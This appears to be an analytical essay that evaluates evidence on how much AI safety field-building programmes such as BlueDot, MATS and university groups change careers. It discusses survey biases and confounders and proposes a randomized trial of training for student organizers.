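BlueDot Impact grew out of reading groups in Cambridge and now runs the best-known introductory courses. 80,000 Hours says that BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom have full-time jobs in AI safety. On its *About us* page, BlueDot now claims to have trained more than 10,000 people, but it does not say how many have such jobs, so we can't update the proportion.

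Dewi Erwan, who runs BlueDot Impact, estimates that two to three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well. The figure of 1,000 would then mean that between a third and a half of them have taken a BlueDot course. When a course is that common, having taken it may show only that someone was interested in the subject. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run the AI safety course, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because they are already interested, so its organizers can't know which of the participants' later steps it caused.

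80,000 Hours allows for this by assuming that the courses made each of the 1,000 people only about 10% more likely to enter the field, which it counts as nearly 100 careers. The estimate is proportional to that assumption, so 2% would give 20 careers and 30% would give 300.

BlueDot has also claimed that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters could not find a definition of an impactful role, the number of graduates or a description of the method.

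#### Coefficient Giving's survey

80,000 Hours also reports that over 60% of several hundred people in the field named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving ran this survey in 2023, asking people to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers (Bergal 2026, *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*). Of 329 respondents, 60% listed a programme or organization that the team was funding. University groups came first, with 82 people (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours with 66 (20%).

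This is useful evidence that people in the field believe groups mattered to them. One of Bergal's interviewees, a researcher at Redwood, said that without the Harvard group he would probably have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do. But the survey covered people who already worked on large-scale risks or seemed likely to, so it left out students who joined a group and then went into banking. It therefore can't show what share of group members went on to work on these risks, since the same 82 people would have named university groups whether those groups had 500 members in total or 50,000.

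Bergal also acknowledges that her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organizations, and that respondents may have had Coefficient Giving's grantees in mind because Coefficient Giving was asking. The answers mainly reflect what happened from 2020 to 2022, when many people still came to AI safety through effective altruism. They therefore help describe the groups that critics complained about, but can't show whether groups improved afterwards. The Seeding Initiative nevertheless cites the survey as a reason to start new groups in 2026.

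### Research placements and the number of organizers

Even if a later survey found fewer members becoming organizers, the cause could be research placements rather than better-informed organizers making their groups less inward-looking.

In a hypothetical group of 100 active members, those with research placements do not organize, and 30% of the others do. If 10 members have placements, 27 of the other 90 organize. If the number with placements rises to 40, 18 of the other 60 organize, a third fewer, although nobody in the group knows more about AI safety than before.

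The last row of the table adds another invented case, in which there are no new placements but better-informed organizers encourage fewer members to join them:

| | Placements | Members without one | Share of those who organize | Organizers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 90 | 30% | 27 |
| More placements | 40 | 60 | 30% | 18 |
| Better-informed organizers | 10 | 90 | 20% | 18 |

The number of organizers drops from 27 to 18 in both cases. To tell the cases apart, one would need to know how many members had placements and what share of the rest organized.

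Even that share can be misleading. If the keenest members get most of the new placements, the students left behind will be less eager to do anything, including organize, and the share will fall for that reason alone. Organizers who know the subject may also help members win placements, for example by telling them which of their research ideas are good. Adjusting the results for placements would then remove part of the benefit of expertise.

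There are more placements than there used to be. Kairos says that the SPAR programme has quintupled in size since Kairos took it over. But the number of students who want a placement has grown too, so we don't know whether a typical group member now has a better chance of getting one.

### Other explanations

Wider public interest in AI could reduce the time organizers spend on growth. Lucy and Josh had hoped to get one to three students excited, and their events drew more than 30 people on average. When students come without much persuading, an organizer can stop advertising and teach instead. Critics in 2022 wanted that change, but an organizer could make it without having learned anything.

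More interest also changes who comes. The British Columbia group welcomed people worried about deepfakes and bias as well as extinction, and most of its members cared mainly about present-day harms, while the organizers wanted to concentrate on extreme risks. Few of those members would take a job in AI safety as the founders understood it, however well the founders explained the subject. A group with a broad audience can therefore lead only a small share of its members into AI safety and still influence as many careers as a small group of enthusiasts.

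Pathfinder now offers stipends only to graduate students, so some undergraduates who would have organized for many hours a week in 2022 may do less because they need paid work.

#### Groups that survive and groups that publish

Groups that collapse rarely publish a report about it. This affects the symptoms and the career results differently.

A student group lasts only if some of its members agree to run it next year. Suppose one group sends all its best members into research and has no successors, while another keeps half of its best members as organizers. The first may be gone in two years, so a later survey of existing groups would find only the second. The surviving groups would look more absorbed in their own growth than the full set of groups, including those that had closed. The British Columbia group came fairly close to having no successors when only one participant from its first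 course wanted to facilitate the next.

Published career results probably err in the other direction, because people with good news have more reason to share it. *Where do MATS alumni go*, an analysis of a 2025 survey, acknowledges that the 123 alumni who answered were heavily skewed toward the engaged and successful. LASR Labs, another research fellowship, says that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security, but Thomas-Walters found the figure only in its recruitment posts. Talos, a policy fellowship, gives its career figure, 58 of 83 alumni, in an appeal for donations.

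Thomas-Walters noticed that AI Safety Camp, one of the least-funded programmes, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish all of it, including the least flattering estimate. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, replied that the camp had probably commissioned it because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to do so. He also said Coefficient Giving had done several detailed internal studies of MATS but never shared them. Funders may therefore know more than the public does, although outsiders cannot check the quality of their studies.

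Criticism can change this fairly quickly. ML4Good, which runs short training camps and was not among the 17, published its own impact assessment after Thomas-Walters' post. The assessment includes a response rate and the cost of each outcome, and ML4Good said it would try to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

### Whether the symptoms moved elsewhere

University groups could look healthier because the meta trap had moved to the programmes their members join next. A student who would have run a club in 2022 might now take a course, do two fellowships and then teach the course. She would not appear as an organizer in any survey of student groups, yet after three years she might still have done little research.

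Some people do move from programme to programme. *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, from the research fellowship ERA, describes one participant who had already completed two technical safety fellowships and was teaching BlueDot courses, and another who had been through ARENA and MARS. These are only two biographies, and a sequence of training programmes, like the one doctors go through, is reasonable if each teaches something new. The first fellow also has a doctorate and does research on AI oversight, so he does more than attend training programmes.

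An early survey of people who took AGI Safety Fundamentals shows why the distinction is hard to measure. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* reports that the vast majority said they would next look for a job, internship or fellowship, so evidently not all of them planned to run reading groups. But a fellowship may be another step toward a job, so an analyst would need to count the two separately.

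The overlap also makes the programmes' results hard to add together, since a university group, BlueDot, SPAR and MATS could each report the same person as a success.

Some field-builders now ask people doing object-level work to switch to field-building. BlueDot Impact published an essay titled *If you are awesome at technical work, do talent*. Bergal, whose team gave away over $150 million in 2025, thinks that many of the people large safety organizations are hiring for technical and policy work could found or help build field-building organizations, and would have more impact if they did. This sounds rather like the advice Wildeford warned about in 2015.

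Whether organizers are in a meta trap depends on what happens to the people they recruit. A researcher who leaves her job to run a fellowship is not in one if most of her fellows do good research. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, agreed with Bergal but put more emphasis on researchers who do some field-building alongside their own work. That would keep recruitment with people who know the subject, much as Cotton-Barratt had wanted in 2022.

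Bergal's post gives a little evidence of where people end up. She asked nine people whose work she values how they came to do it. Four of them do or lead safety research, and five do meta work, as grantmakers, programme directors, event organizers or video presenters. One of the grantmakers is Max Nadeau, the former deputy director of the Harvard group, who now funds technical research. Another former leader of that group, Gabriel Wu, works on alignment at OpenAI. Bergal says that she picked her examples partly to illustrate her argument, and as a funder of field-building she will know a lot of field-builders, so we can't infer from her sample what proportion of people in the wider field do meta work.

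Programmes could detect the problem by following people for longer and recording, two or three years after a course, how many were doing object-level work, how many were working for another programme and how many were still in training. If the last two categories kept growing while the first did not, the meta trap would have moved from the clubs to the fellowships.

### A comparison that could isolate expertise

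Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who only just got into a programme with those who only just missed. The programmes already score their applicants, and people on either side of the cutoff are probably much alike, so a later difference in their careers would mostly be due to the programme. She cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers and later revised his ratings. He had first rated the two strongest performers "somewhat above average" and "below average", which suggests that small differences in score mean little. An evaluator could look up who was working in AI safety 18 months later without a survey.

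This would be a good way to test whether Pathfinder helps organizers, but not whether expertise does, because accepted applicants also get money and mentoring, and applicants just above and below the cutoff may know about the same amount.

The regular turnover of student leaders is a better starting point. Kairos could test each group's old and new organizers by having someone raise objections to the main arguments for AI risk. It could then compare groups whose new organizers knew much more than their predecessors with groups whose new organizers knew about the same. Both kinds of group would see the same growth in fellowships and the same AI news. Suppose the count in the invented example fell from 27 to 18 organizers where knowledge stayed the same, and from 27 to 14 where it rose. Expertise might then explain the additional drop of four.

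It might also explain none of them, because a group that finds a well-informed successor is probably at a university with more researchers nearby, and its members may have better chances of a placement. To rule this out, someone would have to choose at random which organizers get to learn more.

Kairos and the Seeding Initiative could run this trial with new groups. They would choose founders as usual, then randomly assign half of the groups to have their organizers spend 40 paid hours before term reading about AI safety and answering a researcher's objections. Organizers in the other half would spend 40 paid hours learning to run events, budgets and teams of volunteers. The researcher should not offer anyone a placement or an introduction, because that would mix the effect of contacts with the effect of knowledge.

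An examiner who did not know which training the organizers had received would test all of them at the start of term. If both halves did equally well, the training would have failed and the trial could provide no evidence about expertise. Two examiners should score some of the answers independently, because people often interpret the same scale differently.

Each group would keep a list of everyone who came to its first two meetings, including those who never returned. The evaluators would ask the newcomers who consented what they thought the group was for. Organizers would record how they spent their time in two ordinary weeks. After 18 months, the evaluators would find out who was doing object-level work, who was organizing, who had gone on to another programme and who had left AI safety. They should publish these categories before they see any results, so that nobody can redefine success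 afterwards.

The number of groups matters more than the number of students, because members of the same group tend to resemble each other. Suppose 100 groups took part with 30 newcomers each, 10% of newcomers would normally go on to object-level work, and the resemblance within groups was modest (an intraclass correlation of 0.05). The trial would then have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to roughly 15%. With only the 36 universities and colleges on the Seeding Initiative's list, the share would have to rise to about 19% for the same chance of detection. The trial could easily miss a smaller benefit, so finding no effect would not show that expertise made no difference.

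A trial like this would test fluency but not research practice, because evaluators can't randomly assign a research record. It could also miss the most important recruits. Someone who rates applicants for ML4Good said that the top three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that such people are also the most likely to have entered the field without help. But if critics of the groups are right, these are the people a poorly informed organizer drives away, so the evaluators should look separately at newcomers who arrived with strong technical or policy backgrounds.

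Kidd objected to randomizing admission to MATS partly because the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and he thinks powerful AI may arrive within a few years. A trial of organizers' training would not turn away any founder, and it could produce some results sooner. After one term, evaluators would know whether newcomers had received satisfactory replies to their objections and whether those with the hardest objections had come back.
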